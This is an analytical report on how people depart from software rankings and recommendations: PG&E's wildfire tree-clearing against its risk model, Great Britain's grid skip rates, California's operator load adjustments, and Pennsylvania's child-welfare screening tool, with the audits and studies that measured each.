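In 2020, PG&E departed from its own software's output on a much larger scale than the people at Marshall who dismissed individual alarms, apparently without anyone deciding to reject it. The software ranked the company's power lines by wildfire risk, and SB 1011 as introduced would have treated this kind of tool as high-risk. PG&E cleared trees along about 1,878 miles of line that year, but less than 5% of that work was on the 20 highest-risk lines, according to the CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021), which placed the company under enhanced oversight. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the vote was unanimous.

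### How the ranking was supposed to direct the work

PG&E's enhanced vegetation management program cut trees back further than state rules required. The company had about 25,500 miles of local distribution line in high fire-threat areas and planned to work on 1,800 miles in 2020, so its choice of miles mattered. According to a condition on its 2020 wildfire plan, published by the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, 5,500 miles carried 95% of the wildfire risk. If the other 5% was spread over the remaining 20,000 miles, an average mile among the 5,500 carried about 70 times the risk of an average mile elsewhere.

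The Wildfire Safety Division's *Audit Report on PG&E's Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program* (2021) describes the risk model PG&E built in 2018. The model gave each circuit (a local power line) three scores, for how likely the line was to fail, how far a fire would probably spread and with what consequences, and how easily people could escape. It then combined the scores into one and ranked 696 circuits. Ideally, crews would start at circuit 1 and work down the list until the year ended, but permits, weather and blocked roads prevent anyone from following the order exactly.

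### What the auditors compared

The Division, then part of the CPUC, divided the miles PG&E reported completing on the top 20 circuits by the total. It did this for two rankings because PG&E had supplied conflicting ones.

| | September 2020 ranking | January 2021 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Miles cleared on the top 20 circuits | 59.19 | 91.72 |
| Share of all 1,877.94 miles cleared | 3.2% | 4.9% |
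| Top 20 circuits with no work | 4 | 9 |
| Average share of a top 20 circuit's miles cleared | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Lake County News' *CPUC places PG&E into enhanced oversight process* reported that nearly 20 of the 59 miles were on one circuit, at Middletown.

The last row is the most damaging. PG&E cleared about 7.4% of its miles in high-threat areas that year (1,878 of 25,500), but only 4.2% or 4.5% of the miles on an average top 20 circuit. Picking lines at random would probably have cleared a larger share of those circuits.

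This comparison counts only work done in 2020, so a stretch that PG&E cleared in 2019 appears untouched. A low share in 2020 would have been reasonable if the company had already cleared its most dangerous lines. But a court-appointed monitor found that about 59% of the 2019 work was on lower-risk circuits, outside the 100 with much higher scores, according to Courthouse News. The other 41% may have included some of the top 20, so the table probably understates how much of those lines PG&E cleared over the two years. PG&E did not include prior clearance among the three main reasons it later gave for the shortfall.

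The table could also overstate the work, because the mileage came from PG&E's own records. When inspectors visited two sites the company had listed as complete, they found one unfinished and the other not started.

### A change of model version

PG&E gave the Division three rankings between September 2020 and January 2021. Only four of the top 20 circuits in September were still in the top 20 in January. Miwuk 1701 fell from first to 63rd, and Woodacre 1101 fell from second to 180th. The December and January rankings were nearly the same for the highest-risk circuits, so most of the change came between the September and December lists.

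Woodacre 1101 ranked lower because of how PG&E calculated the score, not because the trees along it had become safer. For its 2020 plan, PG&E averaged the wildfire score with scores for capacity, reliability, safety shutoffs and general safety, and called the result the Risk Value Overlay. Wildfire risk therefore made up only a fifth of the score, although the program was meant to prevent wildfires.

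The Division also suspected that a score of 100 meant the lowest risk on the safety scale, although it meant the highest risk on the other four. In a hypothetical example, circuit A scores 90 for wildfire, circuit B scores 60, and both score 50 for capacity, reliability and shutoffs. A is also the most dangerous circuit for general safety, and B is the least dangerous. If 100 means the highest risk on all five scales, A averages 68 and B averages 42. If the safety scale is reversed, A averages 48 and B averages 62, so crews would go to B first.

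A new version of a model also changes which decisions count as departures. A planner who sent a crew to Woodacre would have followed the September ranking but departed from the December one. The Division first heard of the overlay on November 10, 2020, when PG&E used it to dispute an inspection report. Inspectors had found inadequate clearance at two locations, but PG&E replied that there was no defect because it had no work scheduled there under its new ranking. Later that month the company said it had planned the 2020 work with the 2018 model, and in January it said it had used both.

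The September and December labels refer to when the Division received the lists, not when PG&E used them. The company had finalized its 2020 plan, based on the overlay, in April. To avoid this confusion, a utility should record the model version and the line's rank with each job when it assigns the work. It can also score the same year's work against both versions, much as the auditors did. Changing the ranking moved the top 20's share only from 3.2% to 4.9%, so the version change cannot explain such a low share.

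### PG&E's explanation

The CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) summarizes the three main reasons PG&E gave for its failure. Crews spent part of 2020 finishing work left over from 2019. The overlay did not focus exclusively on wildfire. And the company aimed to do 50% of the work on the riskier half of its circuits.

Work left over from 2019 could explain a poor start to 2020, though the resolution does not give the leftover mileage. But this explanation mostly raises the same question about 2019, when crews already did most of their work on lower-risk circuits. The monitor said PG&E had not followed its risk model that year as it pushed to meet a 2,455-mile target. PG&E told the court it "did not programmatically target low-risk line miles", according to Courthouse News. That may well be true, because a manager under pressure to deliver miles can choose the easier ones without a policy to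 do so.

The overlay is a better excuse, but the completed work does not support it. If planners had followed the overlay closely, crews would have concentrated on the circuits it ranked highest. The January list closely matches the overlay at the top, yet nine of its top 20 circuits got no work. If planners had instead corrected for the overlay's faults, more of the work should have gone to the circuits that the 2018 wildfire model ranked highest, but those circuits got only 3.2% of it.

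The 50% goal explains much more. If the two halves of the list have similar mileage, a company that ignores the ranking will do about half its work in the riskier half. PG&E could therefore have met this goal without using the model. In October 2020, it had told the Division that it planned to work on the top quarter of circuits, a much stricter aim.

Mileage targets made the problem worse. PG&E told the auditors that it gave each region a mileage total for the year and a list of circuits to work on. In autumn 2020, PG&E (2020) publicly reported that it had completed 1,624 of its 1,800 miles, or 90%. The program was going well by that measure, which counted a mile on a low-risk line the same as a mile on the most dangerous one.

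### One override compared with a program of departures

Suppose a forester is assigned circuit 8 on the risk-ranked list, finds that a landslide has blocked the only road, and sends the crew to circuit 30 instead. She records this override and the reason for it, so a colleague can check later whether the road was blocked.

PG&E's departures from the ranking did not come with this kind of record. The Division asked PG&E for every factor behind its decision not to prioritize the top 20 circuits with no work. The reasons in the CPUC's summary concern the program as a whole. They don't explain why crews skipped a particular circuit or show whether a forester judged the model to be wrong about it.

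The departure rate is the share of work done outside the part of a ranking that should have come first. For 2020 it was 96.8% against the top 20 circuits in the September ranking and 95.1% against the top 20 in the January ranking. Both figures depend heavily on the cutoff of 20 circuits, and neither should have been zero, because some obstacles are unavoidable. The formula that links an override rate to an error rate does not apply, because a region can meet its mileage target elsewhere and leave a circuit without work even if nobody has reviewed that circuit's rank.

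The 95% figure appears to reflect how PG&E used the model, though an analyst who treated it as an ordinary override rate might infer that the model had drifted badly. Crews departed from both rankings, and they had already favored lower-risk lines in 2019, before the overlay existed. The overlay had serious faults, but they were design mistakes present from the start, not drift.

The 2018 model may also have drifted. The file PG&E supplied in September 2020 was dated February 2019, more than a year and a half earlier. The Wildfire Safety Division (2020) also found that PG&E had not sufficiently addressed the concern that its annual ranking quickly went out of date. But the departure rate is not evidence for or against drift, because nothing indicates that crews skipped lines after finding that the lines' risk had changed. Detecting drift would have required comparing the ranking with fires,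 fallen trees or new inspections.

### What the CPUC ordered

The CPUC placed PG&E in the first of six oversight steps, the last of which can end with the company losing its right to operate. PG&E had to file a corrective plan within 20 days and report every 90 days. The plan's 14 elements included the reasons for any planned work that did not target the highest-risk lines first, how projects were added to or removed from the work list, and any recent or planned changes to the risk models. A senior officer also had to verify that a "substantial majority" of the work went to the highest-risk areas first.

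The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, wanted the CPUC to start at the second step because PG&E had not reported the problem itself. It also wanted PG&E's managers to stop putting "paper compliance" with targets above reducing risk. The CPUC stayed with the first step but demanded more detail about how the company made its decisions. This was sensible, because no one could tell from the mileage figures alone why PG&E had left the most dangerous lines until later.

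### How the oversight ended

PG&E dropped the overlay and set a new goal of doing 80% of its work in the riskiest 20% of "circuit protection zones", the stretches of line between two protective devices. It also adopted a new risk model. According to PG&E (2021), the model scored squares of land 100 meters across, and planners combined the scores with laser measurements of trees and records of earlier clearance.

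In 2021, 98% of the work was in the riskiest 20% of zones, rising to 99.9% in the first half of 2022. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.2% and 4.9% for 2020, because PG&E had changed the model, the unit and the threshold. A fair comparison would score the 2020 work with the 2021 model. Still, 96% of the 2021 work was in the riskiest 10% of zones, so the new definitions are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

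The improvement in record-keeping is just as important. PG&E's work list for 2021 grew from 99 zones to 109, and its reports gave reasons for ten additions:

| Zones added | Reason | What it suggests about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Commitments to communities, and permits | Little |
| 5 | Vegetation had started fires there in 2021 | Possibly that it ranked them too low |
| 1 | A naming error had left out a high-risk zone | A fault in the data or the list, not in the risk score |

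PG&E also reported 88 miles of work left over from 2020, 63 of them in the riskiest 20%. Two internal committees had to approve changes to the list. These records are much closer to real overrides. Someone checking the model should examine the five zones with fires, which were already in the riskiest 20% but had not made the year's list.

The CPUC ended the enhanced oversight on December 1, 2022, according to its *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. The agency had good evidence that PG&E now followed its ranking, but much weaker evidence that the work had reduced fire risk. CPUC safety staff found that PG&E had not compared the model's output before and after the 2021 work.

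### Departures under the 2025 and 2026 plans

PG&E had to explain departures from the risk ranking every 90 days only while it was under enhanced oversight. The company still files wildfire plans, but the CPUC resolution on its 2025 update describes such plans as setting out a utility's understanding of its risk and the actions it proposes. A plan can explain in advance why some work will go to lower-risk lines, but only a later report can show where crews worked.

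PG&E has also changed its ranking again, and its *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes version 4 of the model, which the company used for its 2026–2028 plan. In a revision of that plan, PG&E checks whether each of 11,800 circuit segments contributes more than 1% of the total risk per mile of overhead line, and whether it belongs to the group that makes up the top 5% of that risk. Seven segments exceed the 1% threshold, few enough for an inspector to ask about each one, including the reason for any delay.

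A departure rate for 2026 would not be comparable with the 2020 rate, which was calculated from 696 whole circuits with a different model. PG&E would have to score several years of completed work with version 4 to see whether its crews now do a larger share of their work on the highest-risk lines.

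## Grid dispatch that departs from the computer's choice in Great Britain and California

PG&E's crews passed over high-risk lines for a year before auditors compared their work with the ranking. Staff in electricity control rooms depart from a computer's ranking every day, and two grid operators publish figures on this. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, reports a "skip rate", which measures how much energy its engineers could have bought from a cheaper available unit but didn't. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) reports how far its operators raise or lower the demand forecast by hand before the market software uses it.

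Both figures concern dispatch, which is deciding which power plants and batteries run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand from minute to minute. Software ranks the units by price, subject to limits such as power line capacity and plant start-up times. Staff then send the instructions or let the software send them.

In Great Britain, NESO balances the grid mainly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), a review for NESO by the consultancy LCP Delta, describes how it works. An hour before delivery, each unit's owner tells the control room how much the unit will generate and submits up to five pairs of prices for changing that plan. Each pair contains an offer, the price for generating more, and a bid, the price for generating less. If engineers accept an offer at £90 per megawatt-hour (MWh) when they could have accepted one at £70,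 they have skipped the cheaper unit.

A skip is not always an override. NESO's tool runs the next day and compares what the engineers accepted with the cheapest combination of units, not with the advice they had on their screens. An engineer can therefore create a skip by following poor advice, or avoid one by rejecting that advice in favor of a cheaper unit. This seems to matter in practice. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, a root-cause analysis that concluded in April 2026, found that the control room's dispatch advice had a moderate effect on skips.

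### The formulas and an example with five offers

NESO uses two formulas:

all-Balancing-Mechanism skip rate = skipped energy ÷ all accepted energy

energy balancing skip rate = skipped energy ÷ energy accepted to balance supply and demand

The second formula leaves out "system actions", which engineers take to stop a line from overloading or to hold the voltage steady. In an illustration by NESO, the same skips give a rate of about 10% by the first formula and about 50% by the second. NESO uses the second, formerly known as the post system action rate, in its monthly reports.

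NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) defines skipped energy. For each five-minute period, the tool adds up the energy in the offers that engineers accepted, finds the cheapest available offers that would have supplied the same amount, and counts as skipped any part of those cheapest offers that the engineers did not accept. It does the same calculation separately for bids.

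In an invented example, five units each offer 10 MWh. The price per MWh is £50 for unit A, £60 for B, £70 for C, £80 for D and £90 for E. The control room needs 30 MWh. Unit A is a battery behind a power line that is already full, so its energy can't reach customers, and the engineers accept B, C and D. If the tool treats A as available, the cheapest 30 MWh comes from A, B and C. The engineers have then skipped A's 10 MWh, and the rate is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. If the tool excludes A because of the network limit, B, C and D are the cheapest choice and the rate is zero.

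The table adds two variations and uses the energy balancing formula throughout.

| What the engineers accepted | Rate if A counts as available | Rate after excluding A |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 33% (A skipped) | 0% |
| B, C and E | 33% (A skipped) | 33% (D skipped) |
| B, C and E, with B bought to support the voltage | 50% (A skipped) | 50% (D skipped) |

In the middle row, the exclusion removes a justified skip, but D then replaces A among the cheapest three and counts as an unjustified skip, so the rate doesn't change. In the bottom row, purchase B is a system action, so only 20 MWh remain in the denominator and the rate rises. NESO's *Enhancing Storage in the Balancing Mechanism* (2024) gives other examples, in which one exclusion lowers a rate from 50% to 33% and another raises it to 60%. Excluding legitimate reasons from the data therefore doesn't always lower a control room's rate.

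### What the method leaves out

The tool applies its exclusions in five stages. It first removes offers from wind farms, because they can't generate more than the wind allows. The second stage removes units that need very long notice and units whose extra output would overload a line. The third deals with other system actions, and the fourth removes offers that would reverse an instruction the control room has already given. The last stage removes units that need 31 minutes or more to start or stop, along with pumped-storage plants that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating.

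These choices greatly affect the skip rate, even when the engineers' decisions are the same. An earlier method counted as skipped every rejected offer that was cheaper than the most expensive accepted one, even if the control room did not need that much energy. It gave a skip rate of 87% for all offers in 2023. LCP Delta replaced it with the method in the example above, which gave 71% with the same exclusions and 48% after all five stages.

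LCP Delta's review was independent of the control room, but NESO commissioned it, and the consultants both designed and applied the method. They decided against modeling most network limits because doing so would make the rate harder for outsiders to reproduce. NESO later excluded batteries behind full lines from the count, but it does not publish the line flows and limits behind this exclusion. The change makes the rate fairer to engineers, who can't use those batteries, but an owner whose battery is excluded cannot check whether the line was really full.

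A second review, LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), has a similar gap. It reproduced NESO's calculation of what skips cost and got exactly the same results, but its scope did not include the data showing which units were in merit (among the cheapest that would have met the need), which determine what counts as a skip.

The tool also doesn't account for how much energy a battery has left, so a battery that could run for only two more minutes may look available for the whole five. New grid rules should help by requiring storage owners to report how much energy they can deliver or absorb. Owners must comply by 5 November 2026, according to NESO's *Skip rates* web page. NESO plans to revise the method at the same time, so the new method alone could cause a jump in the rate this winter. A smaller revision in May 2025 raised the volume of skipped offers by about 3%, although nothing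 had changed in the control room.

### Batteries before and after bulk dispatch

Battery owners started the argument over skip rates. In a 2023 letter to the grid operator, the Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, said the operator had skipped large batteries about 80% of the time between November 2022 and May 2023. LCP Delta calculated higher skip rates for 2023, at 93% for battery offers and 94% for battery bids. Long start-up times could not explain these rates, because batteries respond within seconds. Applying the full set of exclusions cut the 2023 rate for all offers from 71% to 48%, but for battery offers only from 93% to 92%.

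Slow tools were a more likely cause. LCP Delta interviewed ten traders, investors and owners of flexible plants, who said control-room engineers used software dating back two decades and preferred large units. The preference is understandable, because large units need fewer instructions. To get 300 megawatts (MW), an engineer could send one instruction to a gas plant or one to each of ten 30 MW batteries. If each instruction takes 30 seconds, the batteries take five minutes, by which time demand has changed again.

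In December 2023, the operator launched the Open Balancing Platform, which can send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with a single command. NESO reports that between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the energy it dispatched from batteries rose by 425% and the number of battery instructions by 1,347%. The average instruction therefore moved about a third as much energy as before, which suggests that engineers had begun to use batteries for much finer adjustments.

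The battery skip rate fell too, to 83% for offers and 78% for bids in the first seven months of 2024. LCP Delta warned that the platform's effect is hard to isolate, partly because the number of batteries was also growing. With all five exclusions applied, the skip rate for all technologies barely changed, falling from 48% to 46% for offers and rising from 50% to 51% for bids. Bulk dispatch probably helped batteries, but it did not make the control room follow price order much more closely overall.

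### The rate in 2025 and 2026

NESO cannot apply its current method to data from before December 2024, so the figures since then form a separate series. The combined rate for bids and offers was between 38% and 43% in the first five months of 2025, 36% in October 2025, and between 29% and 31% in the first five months of 2026. NESO's *Dispatch efficiency beyond energy* (2026) attributes the fall to better control-room tools, which help engineers dispatch in price order and notice skips more easily.

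Much of the gain disappeared in the summer. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the rate rose to 35% in June and 39% in July, only 2.4 percentage points below July 2025. NESO links the rise to low or negative prices and changing conditions. In some cases, engineers may have committed slower plants early and kept batteries in reserve, then needed less energy than expected. If so, the control room faced harder cases that summer, and its judgment may have been as good as in the spring.

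In July, the rate and the volume of skipped energy moved in opposite directions. Engineers skipped 85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of offers, down from 101 GWh in June, but the skip rate for offers rose from 34% to 38% because they needed less energy in total. Compared with July 2025, the combined volume of skipped bids and offers rose from 205 to 241 GWh, but the combined skip rate fell because the total grew faster.

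For batteries, ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) gives an average skip rate of 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. The July rate was about 44% in both years. The volume of in-merit battery energy had almost tripled, from 138 to 374 GWh, so NESO used far more battery energy in price order than a year earlier and also skipped far more.

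Market analysts report much higher skip rates. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that NESO took just 5% of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, a skip rate of 95%. NESO's own rate for battery offers in July was 45%. A 50-point change in one month is hardly plausible, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things, and comparing them would require both definitions. Modo Energy also describes a worsening trend in the title of *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). NESO's figures show the same trend for June and July, but not for the first half of the year as a whole.

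### Why engineers depart from price order

NESO tested 25 possible causes in its root-cause analysis. It generally rated a cause as strong if it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points or affected more than 5% of the skipped or out-of-order energy, and as weak if it changed the rate by less than 0.5 points or affected less than 1% of that energy. The table groups the main results by type of reason.

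| Reason | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and limits missing from the calculation | Units providing frequency response or reserve | Pumped storage spinning on standby | Time a unit needs to change its output |
| Poor data | None | Wind forecast errors; failed links to power plants | Demand forecast errors |
| Operator caution | None | Keeping capacity free before peak demand | Difficult system conditions |
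| Software and tools | Division of dispatch between zones | Dispatch advice; the Open Balancing Platform | None |
| Individual judgment | None | None | Differences between operators |

The top row is the strongest reason not to treat skips as mistakes. If NESO pays a battery to stand ready for a sudden drop in frequency, an engineer is right to leave it alone, but the tool may still record a skip. NESO has since changed the method to account for frequency response and plans to do the same for reserve.

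NESO classifies skips between zones as operators' discretion. They occur when engineers accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one is available in another. But NESO is counting on a system upgrade to fix them, so the tools seem at least as responsible as the people. NESO also lists the Open Balancing Platform, which reduced one cause of skips and may have introduced others.

The weak result for individual judgment does not rule out a habit that all the engineers share, such as a preference for large gas plants. The analysis could compare engineers only with one another, so it would detect someone who skips batteries more than her colleagues do, but not a shared habit. NESO did find a moderate relationship for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, though that finding has clear limitations. The table has no row for workload because the analysis did not rate it separately. The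 analysis involved more than 8,000 combinations of causal models, so some relationships would appear by chance. NESO calls its attempt to combine the causes inconclusive.

Some skips are deliberate and save money. NESO gives the example of batteries in areas where a full line prevents power from leaving. Suppose a battery plans to export and NESO pays it £20 to hold back 1 MWh. The battery still has that energy, so it sells it again for the next half-hour, and NESO has to pay again. After six rounds the cost is £120. If the engineer instead skips the battery, lets it discharge once and pays a wind farm £80 to generate 1 MWh less, NESO saves £40 over the three hours, even though the battery was the cheaper option in each half-hour. NESO will consult on how to handle such batteries from 29 October.

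An explanation from the engineer who made each decision would help to separate these cases. The grid operator already attached a reason code to each action it took in the Balancing Mechanism, but LCP Delta's interviewees found the codes inadequate. Most skips were labelled "zonal management" or "frequency", which gives the type of action but not why a cheaper unit would have been unsuitable. No code covered shortcomings in the IT systems, which many owners believed were the real cause. Some also objected that the operator was assessing its own decisions.

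A better list would have separate codes for a network limit, doubtful data, energy held back for later, lack of time and a fault in the tool. The control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, so engineers could not explain each one. They could explain a random sample of perhaps 200, each during the shift in which it was taken, while they still remembered what had worried them.

### California's load adjustments and out-of-market instructions

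Californian operators intervene earlier, by changing the software's inputs. CAISO's real-time market runs several times for each hour. An hour-ahead run settles hourly trades with neighboring grids, a 15-minute run can start fast plants, and a 5-minute run sets the output of each unit. Each run needs a demand forecast, and an operator can add megawatts to it or subtract them. CAISO's names for this adjustment include load bias, load conformance and imbalance conformance. It is a mild override, like typing a value over a sensor reading.

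For example, suppose the software forecasts demand of 30,000 MW for 7 p.m. Solar output is about to vanish, so the operator adds 1,500 MW to the forecast in the hour-ahead and 15-minute runs. The software arranges enough imports and gas plants for 31,500 MW. By the 5-minute run the evening looks normal, and she adds only 200 MW. The other 1,300 MW was a safety margin in case a plant failed or demand rose faster than forecast.

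CAISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance* (2026), which presents its market monitor's findings, shows that from 2023 to 2025 the hour-ahead and 15-minute adjustments in CAISO's own area were larger than the 5-minute ones during the hours when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) peaks. In most other areas of the western market, the 5-minute adjustments were much larger than the 15-minute ones in 2025. Operators probably make early and late adjustments for different reasons. An operator who adds demand early and then removes most of it is being cautious, while one who adjusts at the last minute is more likely correcting an error she can see, such as a plant that isn't following its instructions.

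CAISO also raises the day-ahead forecast it uses to commit extra plants. It ties this adjustment to a measure of uncertainty, which makes the caution easier to examine. The monitor found that CAISO aimed for the 97.5th percentile, a level that net load should exceed about once in 40 times, on only 4% of days.

Caution costs money if plants start up and customers turn out not to need their power. When a plant's market income doesn't cover its costs, CAISO pays the difference. These payments totaled $151 million across the market, 4% less than the year before. They show that unneeded plants can be expensive, but they have many causes, so the total doesn't measure how much the load adjustments cost.

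An adjustment is hard to express as an override rate because it may alter hundreds of instructions that the operator has neither looked at nor rejected. The monitor instead reports the average size of adjustments, in some charts as a percentage of load. A daily average can hide large adjustments. Adding 1,200 MW for only four evening hours averages 200 MW over the day. If the operator also subtracts 1,200 MW for four hours at midday, the average is zero, even though she intervened for a third of the day. Reporting each hour separately, as the monitor does for its evening comparison, avoids this problem.

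The other kind of intervention is an exceptional dispatch, CAISO's term for an instruction to a plant outside the market's results. Operators use it when the software does not model a need, for example when a town needs a nearby plant to hold up its voltage during line repairs. This is closer to an ordinary override, because it names a plant and replaces the software's decision about it. A count of these instructions means little on its own, because one that runs a 100 MW plant for ten hours involves a thousand times as much energy as one that raises another plant's output by 12 MW for five minutes. Some instructions buy energy that the market would have chosen anyway on price, so an analyst should separate those from real departures.

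Operators can partly substitute load forecast adjustments for direct instructions. An operator who wants more gas plants running in the evening can instruct them directly or raise the load forecast until the software selects them. Raising the forecast leaves no exceptional dispatch in the records, so a fall in out-of-market instructions would be good news only if load adjustments had not risen to replace them.

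According to CAISO's *Market performance and planning forum* (2026), improvements to market processes have reduced the use of the adjustments and lowered costs. If the grid now has too little in reserve, that is harder to observe than lower costs and may become apparent only on a very hot evening when a large plant fails. CAISO should therefore also report how often supply ran short in the hours when operators used to add more.

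### When a published rate becomes a target

In February 2026, NESO's director of system operations set a target for the skip rate to average 30% from January to June (Dyke, 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*). The actual average was 31%. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026), the first proposal was 30% for June alone, and NESO switched to the six-month average to be more ambitious. June's rate was 35%, so NESO would have missed the original target by five percentage points instead of one.

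According to the same document, the lowest achievable rate is about 21%, because NESO can't avoid some skips. Pressure to reduce the rate is useful if it removes avoidable skips. Suppose engineers buy 1,000 MWh for energy balancing and skip 310 MWh, of which 210 MWh was justified. Eliminating 60 MWh of skips would lower the published rate from 31% to 25%, whether or not those skips were justified.

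Avoiding justified skips can be expensive. For example, an engineer might need 10 MWh at 5 p.m. and another 10 MWh at 6 p.m., with a battery offering 10 MWh in total at £70 per MWh. The alternative is a gas plant at £90 per MWh at 5 p.m., but at 6 p.m. the only alternative costs £200 per MWh. Using the battery at 5 p.m. brings the total cost to £2,700, while saving it for 6 p.m. brings the total to £1,600. Saving the battery is £1,100 cheaper but counts as a skip, because NESO assesses each five-minute period separately. An engineer with a skip monitor and a target to meet might well use the battery at 5 p.m., which would also leave her with nothing in reserve if a power station failed before 6 p.m.

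NESO does apply some pressure to reduce skips. Its page on skip rates mentions the monitor and training to help engineers avoid skips. NESO also reports the rate regularly as one of a set of measures, some of which carry "reputational incentives". Labelling could also become a problem, because tagging more purchases as system actions would remove them from the calculation, though the five-offer example shows that this can raise the rate as well as lower it. NESO says that its changes to the method are not meant to reduce the rate and may move it either way. The rate rose after the May 2025 revision, which supports this.

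There is no direct evidence that engineers have given up justified skips. Dyke, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, writes that the work was "never about chasing a metric". Better evidence comes from June, when the skip rate rose by five points in difficult conditions while the target still applied. This suggests that engineers continued to depart from price order when they saw a reason to. That would be harder to believe if NESO judged engineers by their personal skip rates. Its published analysis of individual operators is anonymous and should remain so.

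A target would be safer if it applied only to skips that a reviewer had examined and found avoidable. NESO could then report justified skips without trying to reduce them, and investigate if they fell suddenly. It should also compare the skip rate with signs of trouble on the grid, such as large deviations from the normal 50 hertz frequency. The July report contains both measures and records no large deviation that month. It leaves out the June frequency figures until an outside investigation and a review by Ofgem, the energy regulator, are complete. The report doesn't link the investigation to skips, but without the June figures, outsiders can't yet make the comparison for the month in which the skip rate began to climb.

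## Do people override more when a system goes wrong? Evidence from child welfare and hospitals

NESO's skip rate measures the amount of cheaper energy that its engineers pass over, but it can't show whether they override their software more often when the software is wrong. No published study appears to have tested this in an electric or gas utility. A test would need a known fault, a record of how staff treated the faulty and the correct outputs, and a later check on whether the staff or the software was right. The closest work in the power industry concerns prototypes. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, for example, evaluates whether a neural network that recommends responses to grid problems is ready for control-room staff to use.

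Child welfare agencies and hospitals have the records that utilities lack. In Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-welfare tool to show wrong scores to staff deciding real cases. Hospitals log large numbers of computer warnings that doctors dismiss, and researchers have checked samples of those decisions against patients' charts. Hotline workers and doctors have very different jobs from control-room operators, so the percentages from these settings don't carry over to utilities, but the reasons people caught or missed errors are more likely to apply.

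### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected neglect or abuse, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The tool draws on government records about the people involved and estimates two risks for each child: that the agency will remove the child from home, and that someone will report the child again. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the call, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval. By contrast, SB 1011 as introduced would have required approval to accept an output.

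Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool often displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those that correct data would have produced for 11,802 calls. The comparison left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

Workers made up for many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations tended to support the workers' decisions. The agency offered services to more than half of the underscored families it investigated in that band, compared with 15% of the others.

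There is much less evidence on mistaken flags. Flags are the only outputs here with a clear override rate, because a score of 14 isn't a definite recommendation. Workers overrode 34% of flags, meaning they didn't investigate the call, and 43% of mistaken flags. That difference is what one would hope for, but a later analysis of nearly the same data found only 41 mistaken flags. If the first analysis had about as many, four more investigations of those calls would have erased the difference.

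The comparison of scores also can't show that anyone recognized a particular score as wrong. A worker who never looked at the screen would still have investigated more of the underscored families, because they were at higher risk. The workers did use the scores, though not blindly. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

The later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that the fault had not affected calls at random. Among calls with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had nearly three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Workers apparently learned from the call or the records that these families were in more danger than even the correct score indicated.

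The second paper's results for mistaken flags weakly suggest the opposite of the first's. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a family that the tool had wrongly flagged than a similar family without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. That would be automation bias, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

### Why the override rate would not have revealed the fault

The second paper gives the number of calls with and without flags, which shows how large the fault was.

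| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct data called for no flag | 41 | 8,056 |

These counts and the percentages from the first paper give a rough estimate of the override rate a manager would have seen. Workers overrode about 317 of the 932 displayed flags, or 34.0%, and only about 18 of those 317 were mistaken. Without the mistaken flags, the override rate would have been 33.6%. Even if ten times as many flags had been mistaken, the rate would have risen only to about 38%, because workers overrode correct flags almost as often as mistaken ones.

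The more serious error was the 1,958 missing flags. If a worker investigated one of those families, that correction would not have appeared in the override rate for flags, because there was no flag to override. The number of flags was a far better warning. The tool flagged 9% of calls when it should have flagged 26%, and the county could have estimated the 26% in advance by running the model on old calls. Likewise, if a utility's image-reading tool suddenly found a third as many cracked insulators as usual, that count would be more informative than the inspectors' override rate.

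The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but that this might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. The researchers give three likely reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers heard the caller's account, they could look up records in which the data was still correct, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, because nobody varied the workers' access to records or their training.

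### Later work on the tool and a trial elsewhere

These results describe calls up to December 2017, and the county has since changed the tool. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the software now also has a low-risk default, which is not to investigate if the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly". The low-risk default reveals some corrections that the old design would have missed, because a worker who investigates such a family now has to reject an explicit output.

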